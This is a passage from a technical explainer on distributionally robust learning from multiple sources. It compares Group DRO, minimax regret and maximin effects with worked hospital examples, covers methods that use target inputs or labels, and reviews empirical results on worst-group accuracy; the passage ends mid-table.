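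Removing the noise also extends the guarantee to some targets that are not mixtures. Suppose a new hospital has an average outcome of 1.75 and noise of 4. Even a perfect model has a risk of 4 there, above Group DRO's bound of 1.0625. Freni and colleagues prove that the bounds on regret and explained variance still hold at such a hospital if its inputs have the same distribution as the sources' and its regression function is a weighted average of theirs. For regret, the model class must also contain all such averages. The regret bound of 0.25 limits only the avoidable part of the error, so the total risk could be as high as 4.25.

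### Regret and the smallest ball

If the inputs have the same distribution at every source and the class contains every $f_l$, the regret at source $l$ is the mean squared distance from $f$ to $f_l$. Minimising the largest regret therefore means finding the centre of the smallest ball that encloses all the source functions. With two sources, the centre is the midpoint of their two functions.

With more sources, only those on the surface of the ball affect the solution. Suppose each source has a linear model with two uncorrelated inputs of mean 0 and variance 1, and the coefficients are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1). The smallest ball containing all three points has centre (2, 0) and radius 2. The third source lies inside it and has no effect. If its coefficients were (2, 3), it would lie outside, and the centre would move to about (2, 0.83). Mo and colleagues prove that in linear regression the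 minimax-regret model matches a single source's model only when all the sources have the same coefficients.

Under log loss, KL divergence takes the place of squared distance, which is where the earlier prediction of 7.7% came from.

When the inputs differ between sources, the minimax-regret rule is usually no longer a fixed average. Suppose the average outcomes are still 2 and 1, but 75% of source 1's patients and 25% of source 2's have input A, and the rest have input B. The rule predicts 1.75 for A and 1.25 for B, because the input helps identify the source. The highest regret falls from 0.25 to 0.19.

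Freni and colleagues handle such cases with random forests, which average many decision trees. They first grow ordinary trees, each of which sorts patients into small groups and gives each group one prediction. They then keep the groups but recompute all of a tree's predictions together to minimise the worst source's regret. This second step is a convex problem, and using regret instead of risk only shifts each source's objective by a constant.

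*Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (Zhang, Huang and Imai, 2024) applies minimax regret to the effect of a treatment on different kinds of patients. The loss compares a prediction with the difference between a patient's outcomes with and without treatment, but nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient. The noise, which is the variance of these differences, is generally impossible to estimate, even with unlimited data. Regret avoids this problem because it depends only on the average effect for patients with given inputs, which a randomised trial can estimate. The solution is a weighted average of the sites' own models. Computing the weights requires those models and a sample of inputs from the target, but no individual records from the sites.

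A guarantee on regret can also extend to hospitals outside the set of mixtures if the sources are random draws from a larger population. Mo and colleagues bound the highest regret over that population, assuming that hospitals close to the worst case are not too rare. Their bound has one error term that shrinks as the number of records per source grows and another that shrinks as the number of sources grows, so adding patients at two hospitals does not reduce the second term.

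### Explained variance and the point nearest zero

Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the coefficients that maximise the lowest explained variance across sources *maximin effects*. They prove that, when the inputs have the same distribution in every source, these coefficients are the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the sources' coefficients, so they are zero if the hull contains zero.

In one of their examples, two independent inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The first has a coefficient of 1 everywhere, while the second's coefficient varies evenly from $-4$ to 6.

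| Criterion | Coefficients | Explained variance when the second coefficient is $-4$ | Explained variance when it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | (1, 1) | $-8$ | 12 |
| Minimax regret | (1, 1) | $-8$ | 12 |
| Maximin effects | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

Minimax regret gives the same answer as pooling here because the centre of the range is also its average. A model with negative explained variance does worse than always predicting zero. This cannot happen with maximin effects on any mixture, because predicting zero is always an option and has an explained variance of zero.

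In this setting, maximin effects keep what the sources share. An effect that is positive at every source stays positive, because any weighted average of positive coefficients is positive. The usual summary is that maximin effects also remove effects whose sign varies, but this requires more conditions. If two sources have coefficients (1, 2) and (2, $-1$), the nearest point to zero is (1.5, 0.5), and the second input keeps a positive coefficient although its sign varies. This happens because the two coefficients change together. Correlation between inputs can have a similar result. If the inputs in the table had a correlation of 0.5, the second coefficient would be $-0.5$ rather than 0.

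Guo (2020), in *Transfer Learning with Multi-source Data*, more cautiously describes effects with varying signs as generally not significant. Guo used maximin effects to look for genetic variants that affect yeast colony growth in the same direction across several media. The results supported a stable effect for the gene KRE33, while some variants with a significant effect in one medium had no significant maximin effect.

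Significance is hard to judge because the solution depends on estimated weights, which may not be even approximately normally distributed. Ordinary confidence intervals can then miss the true value too often. Guo instead samples many possible sets of weights around the estimate, so that at least one is likely to be very close to the true weights, and builds the interval from these samples.

In *Magging*, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) fit a separate model to each source, then combine them with the weights that minimise the average squared prediction. An effect common to all the models survives because no choice of weights can average it away. Once the models are fitted, the weights do not depend on the outcomes, and finding them is an easy quadratic problem with only one variable per source. However, Freni and colleagues prove that combining models with fixed weights does not generally solve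 the worst-case problem when the sources' inputs differ.

### A source far from the others

An unusual source affects the two replacements very differently. Suppose we add a third source, with noise of 0.5, to the two whose average outcomes are 2 and 1.

| Average outcome at source 3 | Group DRO | Minimax regret | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No third source | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
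| $-10$ | about $-4$ | $-4$ | 0 |

Under minimax regret, one distant source can move the prediction arbitrarily far, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann object to the criterion for this reason. Bühlmann and Meinshausen show that, when the inputs have the same distribution in every source, adding a source either leaves the maximin effects unchanged or moves them closer to zero.

That helps protect against a faulty source with extreme outcomes, but not against an uninformative one. If the inputs carry no information about the outcome at one hospital, its coefficients are all zero, so the maximin effects are also zero, however well the inputs predict outcomes elsewhere. Minimax regret would still use the inputs. For example, with coefficients of 0 at one hospital and 2 at another, it would choose 1.

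### Finding each source's lowest risk

Minimax regret needs a benchmark for each source, which can't be observed directly. Mo and colleagues estimate it by training a separate model on each source and recording the lowest average loss on that source's data. This estimate is usually too low because the model fits some of the noise. If the estimate for source 1 is $e$ below the true benchmark and everything else is exact, the weight on source 1 in the two-source formula becomes $1/2+e/(2D)$.

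For linear regression with an intercept and 52 inputs, the number in the Dutch hospital data, the training loss is too low by an average of $53/n_l$ times the noise. With noise of 1, this shortfall is 0.005 for Maasstad's 10,092 patients but 0.265 for a hospital with 200. If $D=1$, the small hospital's weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.63. Regret therefore removes the influence of noise completely only with unlimited data.

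If a neural network can fit every source's training data perfectly, the estimated benchmark is zero for every source. Minimising the worst regret on those data is then the same as minimising the worst risk, so the method needs separate validation data. Validation losses tend to overestimate the benchmark instead, because a model trained on a small sample usually does worse than the best model in its class.

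The benchmark also depends on the model class. Suppose the outcome follows a curve at one hospital and a straight line at another, and the class contains only straight lines. Minimax regret treats the error from fitting a line to the curve as unavoidable, although a more flexible model could remove it. A high benchmark can therefore result from an inadequate model or inadequate inputs rather than noisy outcomes.

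Minimax regret can also be NP-hard when the mixture weights are restricted to a general convex set, while the other two criteria remain tractable. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* gives the intersection of several ellipsoids as an example of a hard case. Finding the centre is feasible when the restricted set is a polyhedron, such as one defined by limits on individual weights.

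Even when the minimax regret problem is easy to solve, its answer may be unhelpful because it may not depend on the size of the set of mixtures. Suppose someone expects a weight of 0.6 on source 1 in the running example and allows an error of 0.1 either way. Minimax regret predicts 1.6, the middle of the range, and would predict the same for an allowance of 0.05 or 0.2. Group DRO predicts 1.7 and explained variance predicts 1.5, and both move further from 1.6 as the allowance grows. The paper proves that the minimax regret prediction does not depend on the size of a set centred on the prior guess, if distance is measured between predictions and the set stays inside the simplex. It argues that the size of the set ought to affect the rule.

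### What counts as zero

Explained variance needs no estimate of the lowest risk, but it depends on which outcome value is recorded as zero. In the running example, it can change if a hospital network subtracts a constant from every recorded outcome before training and adds it back to the predictions.

| Constant subtracted | Group DRO | Minimax regret | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1 |
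| 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 2 |

The patients are the same in every row, yet the explained-variance rule moves from one source's average to the other's. Centring the outcomes within each source prevents this when a constant is added to the outcomes, but not when a multiple of a covariate is added. For example, predicting a patient's weight at discharge can give a different rule from predicting the change in weight since admission, even though the two outcomes differ only by the admission weight. Mo and colleagues show that Group DRO and minimax regret do not have this problem.

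Replacing the zero baseline with the pooled model or the minimax-regret model does not help. Meinshausen and Bühlmann explain that any baseline inside the convex hull makes the problem trivial, because no other predictor can improve on it at every source and the solution is the baseline itself. A useful baseline therefore has to lie outside the hull and needs its own justification. Zero is justified when outcomes average zero and the user mainly wants to avoid doing worse than a model that ignores the inputs.

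The choice matters less when the minimax regret is small. Mo and colleagues prove that, in linear regression with the same inputs in every domain, the minimax-regret rule's lowest explained variance falls short of the best possible by at most the minimax regret. In the running example the shortfall is 0.25, which equals this bound.

Outside regression, explained variance can also fail to remove the effect of noise. In principal component analysis with $p$ measurements and $k$ combinations, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every measurement adds $k\sigma^2$ to the variance that the combinations capture and $(p-k)\sigma^2$ to the variance they miss. With ten measurements, two combinations and a noise variance of 0.5, noise adds 1 to the captured variance and 4 to the missed variance. A noisy source therefore appears well represented when judged by captured variance and badly represented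 when judged by missed variance. Fries and colleagues show that the noise cancels in the regret, and they recommend using regret to learn common combinations when noise levels differ across sources, even if the final goal is to capture variance.

Using measurements of carbon dioxide, water and energy exchange between ecosystems and the air, they tested a version of regret that first scales each source by its total variance. Over 20 splits into source and target regions, the lowest proportion of variance explained in the unseen regions was typically 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than with pooled data. The average over the source regions fell by 7.5%. This supports worst-case training but does not show how much of the gain came from choosing regret.

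### When total error matters

Group DRO's sensitivity to noise can be appropriate. Suppose a regulator requires a mean squared error of at most 1.1 at both sources in the running example. The Group DRO rule meets this limit, with an error of 1.06 at each source, but the minimax regret rule exceeds it at source 1, with an error of 1.25. Compared with minimax regret, Group DRO lowers the risk at source 1 by 0.19 and raises it at source 2 by 0.31. This is a poor trade-off if every unit of error matters equally, but it could be justified if patients who already face the largest errors should have priority.

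The choice of criterion also depends on where the noise comes from. If outcomes at source 1 vary more between similar patients, the extra error affects those patients, and there is a case for counting it. If source 1 has a less accurate measuring instrument, the recorded outcomes are noisier but the patients' true outcomes are no harder to predict. Group DRO would then make predictions worse at source 2 because of errors in source 1's records, so regret is the better criterion.

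## How can knowledge of the target shrink the uncertainty set?

A hospital that plans to install a readmission model may know which source its patients resemble most, nearly always has their charts, and may have followed a few of them long enough to record outcomes. Group DRO uses none of this information. Each kind can exclude some implausible targets from the uncertainty set, but using it requires an assumption that may be wrong.

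### Staying near a reference mixture

Suppose the hospital has a rough idea $q^0$ of its mixture weights. One option, which *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* adopts, is to let the adversary choose only weights within a distance $\rho$ of that guess:

$$\mathcal{H}=\big\{q \text{ in the simplex}: \|q-q^0\|_2\le\rho\big\}.$$

At $\rho=0$ only one mixture remains, and the method reduces to ordinary training with fixed weights. Once $\mathcal{H}$ covers the whole simplex, it becomes Group DRO. As long as the ball stays inside the simplex, the worst-case risk is

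$$\sum_l q^0_l R_l(f)+\rho\,\sqrt{\sum_l\big(R_l(f)-\bar R(f)\big)^2},$$

where $\bar R$ is the plain average of the source risks. The radius therefore sets the size of a penalty on unequal risks.

In the earlier example with a single input, class 1 has probability 0.9 at source 1 and 0.2 at source 2, and Group DRO predicts 0.5 under log loss. Suppose the hospital believes that its weight on source 1 is 0.8 and allows for some error either way. The adversary moves the weight as far towards 3/7, the least favourable value, as that error allows.

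| Allowed error in the weight | Prediction | Worst risk in the allowed range | Risk if the true weight is 0.8 | Risk if the true weight is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.38 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Allowing for an error of 0.1 in the guessed weight raises the risk by about 0.01 if the guess is right and lowers it by 0.14 if the true weight is 0.2.

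When the true weights lie outside $\mathcal{H}$, only a weaker guarantee holds. If moving a share $\delta$ of the total weight between sources turns an allowed mixture into the true one, the risk exceeds the original guarantee by at most $\delta$ times the gap between the highest and lowest source risks. In the second row, that gap is 0.56 and the weight has to move from 0.7 to 0.2, so the bound is $0.62+0.5\times0.56=0.90$, which equals the actual risk. Under full Group DRO, the shift adds no risk here because the two source risks are equal.

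### Taking the inputs from the target

Charts are much easier to obtain than outcomes, so the hospital may know its input distribution $Q_X$ well. *Conditional Group DRO*, which Guo and colleagues propose for classification, keeps that distribution fixed and mixes only the sources' outcome rules:

$$\min_f\ \max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^{L} q_l\,\mathbb{E}_{P_l}\big[\mathrm{loss}(f(X),Y)\mid X\big]\Big].$$

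Each corner of this set is a hypothetical hospital with the target's patients and one source's outcome rule. The weights $q_l$ on the outcome rules are the same for every chart, whereas in a mixture of joint distributions the weights on the rules depend on how common the chart is at each source. As shown earlier, that dependence disappears if every source has the input distribution $Q_X$, so the two uncertainty sets are then the same.

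When the input distribution differs between sources, Group DRO can give too little protection. Let $X$ equal 1 for 90% of patients at source 1 and 10% at source 2. The outcome is $Y=X$ at source 1 and $Y=1-X$ at source 2, and the loss is squared error. In an even mixture, 90% of the patients with $X=1$ come from source 1, where their outcome is 1, and 90% of those with $X=0$ come from source 2, where their outcome is also 1. The best predictor for the even mixture is therefore 0.9 for everyone. Its risk is 0.09 at both sources, so it is minimax and $V=0.09$.

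Now suppose half of the target's patients have $X=1$. Under either source's outcome rule, the prediction of 0.9 is off by 0.1 for half of the target's patients and by 0.9 for the other half, which gives a risk of 0.41. Conditional Group DRO predicts 0.5 for everyone and has a risk of 0.25.

| Target with balanced inputs | Group DRO (predicts 0.9) | Conditional version (predicts 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
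| Source 1's outcome rule | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Source 2's outcome rule | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Even mixture of the two sources' patients | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Group DRO looked safe because the inputs on which it makes errors are rare at each source. Its uncertainty set contains no hospital with balanced inputs and source 1's outcome rule. But the conditional set doesn't contain the hospital in the last row, where 90% of patients have outcome 1 whatever their input, because no fixed weights on the two outcome rules give that rate for every input.

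Neither set contains the other, so knowing the target's inputs replaces Group DRO's set rather than just shrinking it. Which set fits better depends on how the target arises. A referral centre that admits patients from both source populations resembles the last row. The conditional set is a better fit for a hospital that has its own population and whose outcomes follow one source's rule or a fixed blend of the two.

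### Records that nobody has

Group DRO can estimate each source's risk by averaging the loss over that source's records, but the conditional version needs records that pair the target's inputs with a source's outcomes, which no hospital has.

One remedy is *reweighting*, which multiplies the loss on each record from source $l$ by the density ratio $\omega_l(x)=Q_X(x)/P_l(x)$. This ratio is how common the record's inputs are at the target relative to the source. The weighted average then has the right expected value. In the example above, source 1's records get a weight of 5 when $X=0$ and 0.56 when $X=1$, so a tenth of its records supply half of the estimate. Reweighting fails entirely for inputs that never occur at a source. Maasstad has no cardiac surgery patients, so its outcome rule for them cannot be estimated from its records.

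The other remedy is to fit a model to each source and apply it to the target's charts. This avoids large weights, but any error in a fitted model carries over into the estimated risk.

Guo and colleagues combine the two for log loss. In a logistic model with coefficients $\theta$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{\theta^\top X})-Y\,\theta^\top X$. The first term depends only on the target's inputs. A source therefore affects the objective only through the average of $P_l(Y=1\mid X)\,X$ over the target's patients. They estimate this average in two steps:

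1. Average $\hat f_l(X)\,X$ over the target's charts, where $\hat f_l$ is the fitted probability model for source $l$.
2. Add the average of $\hat\omega_l(X)\,(Y-\hat f_l(X))\,X$ over source $l$'s records, which corrects the first step where the model was wrong.

This technique is called *double machine learning*. Its remaining bias is roughly the product of the errors in $\hat f_l$ and $\hat\omega_l$. If both errors shrink as $n^{-0.3}$, then with 10,000 records, ignoring constants, each is about 0.063 and their product is about 0.004, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.01.

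Under squared error, the solution simplifies to a fixed weighted average of the sources' regression functions because every hypothetical hospital in the conditional set has the same inputs, as in the earlier case of sources with identical inputs. In the example, this average is $\frac12X+\frac12(1-X)=\frac12$. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that each hospital can therefore train its own model and share it without releasing patient records, although estimating the density ratios requires sending the target's charts to the sources.

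### Does using the target's inputs help?

Guo and colleagues compared conditional Group DRO, Group DRO and ERM in a simulation with two sources and a binary outcome. Each patient had four inputs. These followed standard normal distributions at both sources, and at the target they had the same spread but means of $-1$, $-1$, 1 and 1. The logistic coefficients were $(-0.4,-0.4,0.2,0.2)$ at source 1 and $(1,1,0.2,0.2)$ at source 2. The simulation used 4,000 labelled records in total and 10,000 unlabelled records from the target.

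Conditional Group DRO had a lower worst-case risk over the conditional set than either of the other methods at every tested share of source 1's records.

The coefficients suggest why Group DRO did worse than the conditional version. For an average patient at the sources, both outcome rules give a probability of 50%. For an average patient at the target, source 1's rule gives 77% and source 2's gives 17%. Group DRO trained mostly on patients for whom the two rules' predictions differ less than they do for target patients.

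In a second simulation, the two methods had almost identical errors when the target's inputs had the same distribution as the sources' inputs. When the mean of each target input shifted by 0.5, Group DRO had a higher worst-case risk than the other method. Both results are consistent with the theory, but they do not show which uncertainty set is more likely to contain a real target.

A test with air-pollution data comes closer to that question. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* used weather to predict the concentration of fine particles at 12 monitoring sites in Beijing, with five sites as sources and the other seven as targets. In 15 of 16 seasons, the version with target inputs explained more of the variance at its worst target site than Group DRO, ERM or ERM with reweighted inputs did at theirs. The exception was winter 2015, when Group DRO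 did slightly better. Part of the advantage over Group DRO may come from the type of model, because Group DRO trained a neural network while the other methods used boosted decision trees.

### Why the estimate may not be normally distributed

As with maximin effects, the usual confidence interval for a coefficient in the robust model can fail, because the mixture weights are estimated and the coefficient's estimate may not be approximately normally distributed.

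The earlier formula for two sources under squared error illustrates both ways in which it fails. The weight on source 1 is

$$\frac12+\frac{s_1-s_2}{2D},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $s_l$ is the noise at source $l$ and $D$ is the mean squared distance between the two regression functions. If the true value is exactly 1, sampling error pushes the estimate above 1 about half the time, and the cut-off moves all of those estimates to 1. The result is a lump at one value, which no normal distribution has. If the sources are nearly identical, $D$ is close to zero and small errors have large effects. With $D=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in the noise gap changes the weight by 0.5.

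Log loss has no such formula, but Guo and colleagues observed the same two patterns. When two sources differed sharply in one coefficient, most of the 500 simulated weights on the first source were close to zero. With four nearly identical sources, the estimated weight varied widely between 0 and 1. The distribution of the first coefficient was far from normal in both cases, although it looked normal when the sources differed clearly but less sharply.

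They extend the sampling method that Guo developed for maximin effects. They draw several hundred sets of plausible weights and discard the extreme draws. For any fixed weights the coefficient is approximately normal, so they build an ordinary confidence interval for each remaining draw and take the union. Log loss has no closed-form solution for the weights, so they compute the weights from a quadratic approximation to the objective around the estimated model.

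In the simulations, the union covered the true coefficient about 95% of the time in every setting, while intervals based on normality or on resampling the data covered it less often in the difficult settings. The theory requires far more unlabelled target records than labelled source records, and it excludes sources that are too similar. The interval is for the coefficient of the minimax rule, which may differ from the coefficient that fits the target best.

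### When the target really is a mixture

Someone who believes the target is a mixture of the sources' joint distributions can learn much more from the target's charts. In the example with balanced inputs, a mixture with weight $q$ on source 1 has $X=1$ for a share $0.1+0.8q$ of its patients. A share of one half therefore means that $q=1/2$, which determines the outcome rule without any outcomes from the target. The best prediction is then 0.9 for everyone.

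Zhan, Xiong and colleagues (2025) build a method called DORM on this idea in *Domain Adaptation Optimized for Robustness in Mixture Populations*. One application is predicting disease from genes in people of mixed ancestry when most available data come from people of a single ancestry. DORM chooses the mixture weights under which the target's inputs are most likely, then uses Bayes' formula to compute that mixture's outcome rule. The inputs used to find the weights can include diagnostic codes and laboratory results, even if the final model uses only genes.

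Estimating the densities of many inputs is difficult, so Zhan and colleagues train classifiers to distinguish each source from a reference sample and convert the predicted odds into density ratios. Given these ratios, only $L-1$ free weights remain to be estimated from the target's records, which is feasible with a fairly small sample. But if the sources have nearly the same input distribution, these records carry little information about the weights.

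The mixture assumption may also be wrong in a way that charts cannot reveal. Balanced inputs are equally compatible with source 1's outcome rule, for which predicting 0.9 has a risk of 0.41. DORM therefore allows the target's outcome rule to depart from the fitted one:

$$(1-s)\,\hat P(y\mid x)+s\sum_{l=1}^{L}\delta_l\,P_l(y\mid x),\qquad 0\le s\le s_{\max}.$$

Here $\hat P$ is the fitted mixture's outcome rule, and the adversary chooses $s$ and the weights $\delta_l$. The method maximises the lowest explained variance over this set. The solution is a weighted average of the coefficients of the fitted mixture and the sources, with a weight of at least $1-s_{\max}$ on the fitted mixture. In the example, with outcomes coded as 0 and 1, the solution predicts $0.9-0.4\,s_{\max}$.

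| $s_{\max}$ | Prediction | Risk if the target is the even mixture | Risk if it has either source's outcome rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first step away from full trust costs only 0.01 if the mixture assumption is right and saves 0.07 if it is badly wrong.

### A few outcomes from the target

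A small number of outcomes can help us judge how much to trust the fitted mixture, which we can't judge from charts alone. Zhan and colleagues use target labels, which may be noisy, to tune the size of DORM's uncertainty set.

Target labels can also supply the reference weights for a restricted set. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* simulated a target whose regression function gave weight 0.6 to one source and about 0.13 to each of three others. It fitted a combination of the source models to 20, 50 or 100 labelled target records, then allowed only weights within a radius of the fitted weights. Even with 20 labels, the resulting model explained more of the target's variance than the model that allowed every mixture, but this advantage disappeared as the radius grew.

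When the radius was small, centring the set on equal weights did worse than using no prior. The target's true weights are 0.40 away from equal weights, so any ball with a smaller radius excluded them.

A model trained only on the target's labels did poorly with 20 or 50 of them. With 100, it did better than the method that allowed every mixture but worse than the one that combined labels with source models. The simulation suits the combined method because the target was exactly a fixed-weight mixture of the source functions. At one Beijing monitoring site, where the target need not be such a mixture, a prior based on about 100 labelled summer records also did better than no prior. A prior of equal weights helped in some years and hurt in others.

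### Letting the inputs move as well

A newly opened hospital may have few charts, so its records give a poor estimate of $Q_X$. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, allow for uncertainty in both the inputs and the outcome rule. They keep the mixture weights within a radius $\varepsilon_2$ of a reference vector and let each target input move by up to $\varepsilon_1$. They measure this movement as the distance between features that a trained neural network computes from the inputs, because small distances between raw images mean little.

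Each training step has three parts:

1. Move the features of a target record in the direction that raises the current classifier's loss, up to the limit $\varepsilon_1$.
2. Increase the weights of the source models whose predictions for that record the classifier matches worst, then bring the weights back within $\varepsilon_2$.
3. Update the classifier to match the weighted average of the source models' predictions for the original record.

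Kim and colleagues trained on house numbers from street photographs and tested on MNIST handwritten digits, with only ten unlabelled target images per class. A classifier trained only on the source was 59.6% accurate. The basic version of their method reached 87.0%, compared with 66.8% for the best competing method. In another task with equally few target images, accuracy was sensitive to $\varepsilon_1$ but hardly changed with $\varepsilon_2$, which supports allowing for input uncertainty when charts are scarce.

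They also tested three datasets with misleading shortcuts. They trained on three of the four groups in each dataset and used the remaining minority group as the target. The table gives accuracy on that group.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (faces) | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, source data only | 48.4% | 35.5% | 0.9% |
| Group DRO, source data only | 61.4% | 63.0% | 3.4% |
| Kim and colleagues, tuned with target labels | 87.3% | 85.0% | 7.5% |
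| Kim and colleagues, tuned without target labels | 83.3% | 76.0% | 4.9% |
| Group DRO with labelled target data | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

These gains are harder to interpret than the ones on digits. All the images in a single group have the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would score 100% on the group. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifier can still tell the classes apart. The first three rows also used labelled target images to choose settings, which could favour classifiers that give that label too often. However, the fourth row shows that much of the gain remains without using labelled target images.

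The sources in all these experiments were ten random subsamples of one training set. In Colored MNIST, every subsample contains much the same link between colour and label. If all the models rely on colour, a mixture of them will too, which may explain why the method barely improved there. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about combining hospitals that really differ.

### Distances to each source

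The hospital may find it easier to say how different it is from each source than to guess mixture weights. It can then use the overlap of Wasserstein balls around the sources:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\cap}=\big\{P:\ W(P,P_l)\le\varepsilon_l\ \text{ for every } l\big\},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance and $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest plausible distance from source $l$. Every additional source can only remove distributions from this set, whereas adding a source to Group DRO can only enlarge the convex hull.

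The two earlier hospitals have normally distributed inputs centred at 0 and 4. The same normal distribution centred at $t$ is $|t|$ away from the first hospital's distribution and $|4-t|$ away from the second's. If both radii are 2.5, the set includes the normal distributions centred between 1.5 and 2.5 and excludes both hospitals' distributions. It includes both hospitals' distributions only if each radius is at least 4. If the radii add up to less than 4, the set is empty, because the two hospitals' distributions are 4 apart.

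If the distance counts differences in both inputs and outcomes, the target's charts give only a lower limit for each radius, because that distance is at least as large as the distance between the input distributions alone. A safe upper limit requires knowledge about outcomes. Li and colleagues point to work with two balls that uses an auxiliary dataset with information about the target to rule out unrealistic distributions.

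One method avoids separate radii by assuming that the sources and the target are independent draws from one population of distributions. It represents each source as a point in a space where similar distributions are close together, then learns a ball around those points. A single parameter controls how conservative this uncertainty set is. The method uses the assumption of a shared population in place of knowledge about the target hospital, and that assumption would fail if someone chose the hospital because it is unusual.

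## Do trained models show the promised worst-case performance?

Group DRO's guarantee applies to the predictor $f^*$ that solves the minimax problem exactly. A neural network trained on finite data may be far from $f^*$, so only experiments can show whether the method works in practice.

Some experiments test the model on new records from the groups it trained on and report the lowest accuracy in any group, or *worst-group accuracy*. This is close to what the objective targets. Others hold out a domain during training and test the model on it, as when a model is used at a new hospital. The guarantee covers a held-out domain only if it is close to a mixture of the sources. Group DRO usually beats ERM on known groups, but it has generally done poorly on held-out domains.

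### When the network fits every group perfectly

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each with a shortcut that works for most of the training examples.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
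| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral towards another | Words such as "never", which suggest a contradiction | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with such a word |

They used standard networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data under three training regimes.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Waterbirds: Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | CelebA: Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | MultiNLI: Group DRO |
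|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, Group DRO gained nothing over ERM on CelebA and less than a point on MultiNLI. These networks are large enough to classify almost every training example correctly, including those in the smallest group, so the training loss is close to zero in every group and therefore on every mixture. A network that fits the training data this well solves both the ERM and Group DRO problems. But a loss near zero on CelebA's 1,387 training photographs of blond men is a very poor estimate of the loss on new ones.

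Sagawa and colleagues say the two methods perform similarly in this regime, but Group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds. Many networks can fit the training data perfectly, and the group weights may influence which one training produces.

The other two rows show the effect of *regularisation*, which means limiting how closely a model can fit its training data. One form is a penalty equal to a constant times the sum of the squared parameters. Sagawa and colleagues raised the constant from the usual 0.0001 to 1 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another form is early stopping, which means training for only a few passes through the data. Early stopping worked on all three datasets, but a stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

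A network that can't fit all its training data gets some of it wrong. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, worst-group training accuracy was only 35.7% for ERM, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so misclassifying them hardly changes the average loss. Regularisation therefore made ERM much worse on the smallest groups, while it allowed Group DRO to work. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than ERM's.

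Even with a strong penalty, small groups lose more accuracy between training and testing than large ones. The drop was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. The adjustment described earlier, which adds $C/\sqrt{n_l}$ to each group's training loss, is meant to correct for this. The best value on validation data was $C=2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of a group with 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group with 3,500. It raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the drops were more even across groups, it gained about one point. With $C=4$, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

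### Is equal weighting enough?

A much simpler method samples every group equally often, which amounts to ERM on an equal-weight mixture. Sagawa and colleagues compared the three methods after tuning each method's penalty and training length, using worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
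| Equal weights | 88.0% | 83.3% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

On both image datasets, equal weighting achieves more than 85% of Group DRO's gain over ERM. The remaining differences are 3.4 and 5.6 points, with standard errors of about 1.7 and 3.6 if we treat the two methods' errors as independent, so they could be partly chance. The 13-point difference on MultiNLI is much too large to be explained by chance. Equal weighting seems to have overfitted the rare group there and hurt performance on the others. Small groups are not always the hardest, and Group DRO can respond to each group's loss rather than its size.

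Later evidence is less favourable to Group DRO. Thudi and Maddison cite 2022 work by Idrissi and colleagues in which training on balanced data sometimes performed better on the worst group than Group DRO did.

Their own method, MixMax, first looks for the least favourable mixture and then trains a model on it. They tested it with XGBoost, a widely used program that builds a sequence of decision trees. The usual Group DRO algorithm can't train such a model because it takes small gradient steps on a fixed set of parameters. They used census records to predict income, and lists of facial attributes from CelebA to predict whether annotators had called a face attractive. They divided each dataset into groups in two ways and used three sets of inputs, which gave twelve tests. The table shows worst-group accuracy in five of them.

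| Test | Separate model for each group | Equal weights | MixMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, young or not, 5 inputs | 63.4% | 53.8% | 57.0% |
| CelebA, young or not, 10 inputs | 68.3% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
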